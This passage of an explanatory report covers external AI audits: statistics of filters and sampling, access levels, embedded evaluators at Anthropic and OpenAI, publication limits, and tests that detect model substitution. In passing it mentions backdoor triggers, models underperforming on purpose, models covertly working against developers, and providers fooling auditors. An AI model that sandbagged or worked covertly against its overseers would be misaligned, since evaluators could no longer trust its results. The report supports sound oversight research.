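| 10,000 | 62.1% to 73.9% |
| No limit | 63% to 73% |

If the filter blocks a share b of the items and the model gets a share s of the others right, the full score lies between (1−b)s and (1−b)s + b. In this example, the auditor could not determine whether the model scores above or below 70 percent, even with a million queries.

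Reporting 70 percent assumes that the model would do equally well on the blocked items. That assumption is hard to defend because the filter blocks items based on their content. In a biology test, it will probably block the questions most relevant to weapons.

Filters also make comparisons less certain. Suppose a second model also gets 70 percent of its answered items right, but its filter blocks only 2 percent of items. Its full score is between 68.6 and 70.6 percent, so the first model's full score could be anywhere from 7.6 points lower to 4.4 points higher.

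The effect on rare failures is even larger. If an auditor sends 2,995 prompts and the filter blocks a tenth of them, about 2,695 answers remain. If none of those answers is a failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on unblocked prompts is below about 0.11 percent. But if the model would fail on every blocked prompt, its failure rate without the filter would be at least 10 percent.

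Whether a blocked item counts as missing depends on the purpose of the audit. If the audit measures how often ordinary users get dangerous help, a block should count as a result, because users face the same filter. But the item is missing if the audit measures what the model could do for someone who gets past the filter. Rewording might get some blocked questions through, but a reworded question is a different item, and repeated attempts to get past a filter may lead to a ban.

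The better remedy is access to the model without the filter. OpenAI has allowed outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety to use models both with and without safeguards, which lets them measure the model's abilities and the effect of the safeguards separately. This access may not remove every gap, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still refuse them without a filter. Refusals can change a score a great deal, as in Astra's tacit-knowledge test.

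### Missing token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, but its provider may return only the text. An auditor who can't see the probabilities has to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. In Miller's example, comparing two models requires five times as many items when using one sampled answer per item instead of the probabilities.

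The difference is much bigger for rare outputs. Suppose a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one particular harmful sentence. If the auditor can have the model calculate that probability, it takes one pass through the model. Estimating it from sampled answers, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes about a million queries.

### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access.

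| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Attacks that calculate which change to an input would do most, study of the model's inner workings, further training |
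| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and results of internal tests | Checks of the data and methods, better-targeted tests |

Black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that this is unreliable for finding failures outside typical test sets, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A trigger made of any five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, too many to search at random on any query budget. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can instead calculate which changes to an input move the model toward the harmful behaviour.

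Black-box results can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An ability that never appears in the model's answers may reappear after a little more training, which a white-box auditor can try. Because black-box access doesn't reveal a system's components, auditors can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter.

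When Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a neural network has learned. Even an auditor with the weights would need to run the model on a sample of realistic prompts to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. Casper and colleagues' proposal is consistent with both points, because they want auditors to have deeper access in addition to queries. They also want every audit to disclose what access the auditors had, because the same result can mean different things at different levels of access.

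Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe most black-box evaluation as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". This is an unfair description of a benchmark that checks whether a model can do a task, but a better one of tests that depend on the model's cooperation, because a model may underperform on purpose.

### Security objections

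Developers have good reasons to restrict access to weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards, and the copy may be very valuable to a competitor or a hostile state. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations could leak confidential data and expose models to theft and tampering.

Several researchers have proposed ways to give auditors the benefits of white-box access without letting them copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's computers but can't remove the weights. Tlaie and Farrell add secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of hardware that protect the data inside them, and contracts that penalise leaks. They also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any single record. At a common privacy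 setting, the noise added to a score on 400 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, which is small compared with the score's existing standard error of about 2.5 points.

A simpler solution is to have auditors work at the developer's offices. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the best format but thought it unfeasible in early 2025. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to it.

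### Who had what access in late 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the outside evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Leading companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

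Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to that commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

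A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
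| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |

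The assessors have limited time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce considers its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

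OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September, after the Hugging Face attack. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

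These restrictions affect sampling, even though conversations with staff are not queries. An employee who knows where a model tends to fail can save an auditor thousands of random prompts. Past transcripts are even more useful because they show what the model did under real conditions and take no new queries. If an auditor reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and finds no serious misbehaviour, the rate in the collection they came from is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the developer picked the 3,000, the result applies only to those transcripts. The right to draw the sample is therefore more useful to an auditor than a large number of transcripts. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

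Governments have separate arrangements. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Ten agents working in parallel on two-hour tasks could make 3,600 attempts in 30 days, more than most agent benchmarks could use. But that is a short time to build new tasks or run a trial with human participants.

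The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. It allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations.

Most academics, journalists and small nonprofits have none of this access and rely on the public interface. They can do more with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and study. According to its list of assessments, METR tested several open-weight models from Chinese developers without company involvement: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models. It assessed the closed models on the list, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, in partnership with their developers.

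### What auditors may publish

Restrictions on publication can bias the public record even if every audit is sound. Suppose an audit has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious problem when one exists, and a 5 percent chance of reporting one by mistake when it doesn't. A clean report then shifts the odds in the model's favour by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Suppose instead that the developer commissions five independent audits and can suppress the unfavourable ones. Even if the problem exists, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one audit will come back clean. Learning only that at least one was clean therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.5.

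Readers therefore need to know how many audits took place and whether the developer could stop publication. OpenAI's 2025 terms required assessors to submit their work for review and written approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR before the new access began. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

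Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. The first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work.

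METR could disclose that these redactions mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than silence because readers know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the calculations or judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

OpenAI's outside assessors have similar rights to explain their limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what it learns from OpenAI employees in its report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of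 the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Whether users get the model that the auditor tested

An audit result applies to the model that answered the auditor's queries. The provider may later update it, serve a cheaper compressed version, or send some requests to a different model. Detecting such a change from benchmark scores can take many queries. If the old and new versions disagree on 10 percent of items, detecting a two-point drop in accuracy takes about 1,950 items. Comparing the answers themselves can reveal a change with fewer queries, because a model's wording can change even when its score doesn't.

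Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their preferred statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares how similar the answers are within each set and across the two sets:

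similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity across the sets

Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a prompt 80 percent of the time, the provider's model does so 50 percent of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Let similarity be 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. The average similarity is 0.68 between two answers from the trusted copy, 0.50 between two from the provider's model, and 0.50 between one from each, so the statistic is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two models behaved identically. To check whether chance could explain the observed value, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the statistic. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character.

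With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against a range of changes, including compression and further training. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of them differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, chance alone would produce one or two such differences. When the answers differ significantly, results from the original model may not apply to the served one, though the served one isn't necessarily worse.

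A dishonest provider could recognise an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times. It could just as easily spot public benchmark questions and accounts that belong to known auditors. The provider could then answer the auditor's queries with the genuine model and other customers' queries with a cheaper one. An auditor whose queries all go to the genuine model will find no difference, however many queries the test uses.

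Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduce this risk by sending each prompt only once:

1. Send a varied set of ordinary prompts to the provider, and collect one answer to each.
2. Generate many answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every answer by how strongly the trusted copy would have favoured its words.
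4. Find where the provider's answer ranks among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt.

If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly, so a cluster near the top or bottom is evidence of a different model. In the paper's experiments on compressed models, harmful retraining, hidden instructions and complete replacement, the test had more power than earlier methods with the same limited number of queries.

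A simplified version shows how many queries such a test might need. With the genuine model, half of the provider's answers should rank above the middle, and this example assumes that 65 percent would with a substitute model. The table gives the queries needed for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, depending on what share of requests the provider sends to the substitute.

| Share of requests that go to the substitute | Queries needed |
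|---|---|
| 100% | 85 |
| 50% | about 350 |
| 30% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 8,700 |

Halving the share of requests that go to a replacement model roughly quadruples the number of queries an auditor needs to detect it. A provider who replaces the model for only a tenth of requests is therefore much harder to catch, though fewer users get the wrong model.

Both published tests need a trusted copy of the model, which an outsider can't have if the model is closed. The outsider can instead save the model's answers from one date and compare them with answers from a later date. This can detect a change, but it can't show which version the developer evaluated. Regular monitoring raises the risk of false alarms. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent, so each test needs a much stricter significance threshold.

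An unannounced update in the middle of an audit can also produce a score that describes neither version of the model. If the old version would score 70 percent and the new one 76, an audit split evenly between them would average 73 percent. The auditor can guard against this by repeating a fixed set of prompts throughout the audit and running the other items in random order. If the repeated prompts show a change, the auditor can report the results before and after it separately, each with a wider margin of error.

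Auditors with early access to a closed model could save its answers before release and compare them with the public service's answers afterwards, which other outsiders can't do. Publishing that comparison may be difficult, because the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 make outputs of any version not yet public confidential. This restriction ends if OpenAI releases the version the auditor tested, but if it releases a different one, the auditor needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the answers that would prove the difference.
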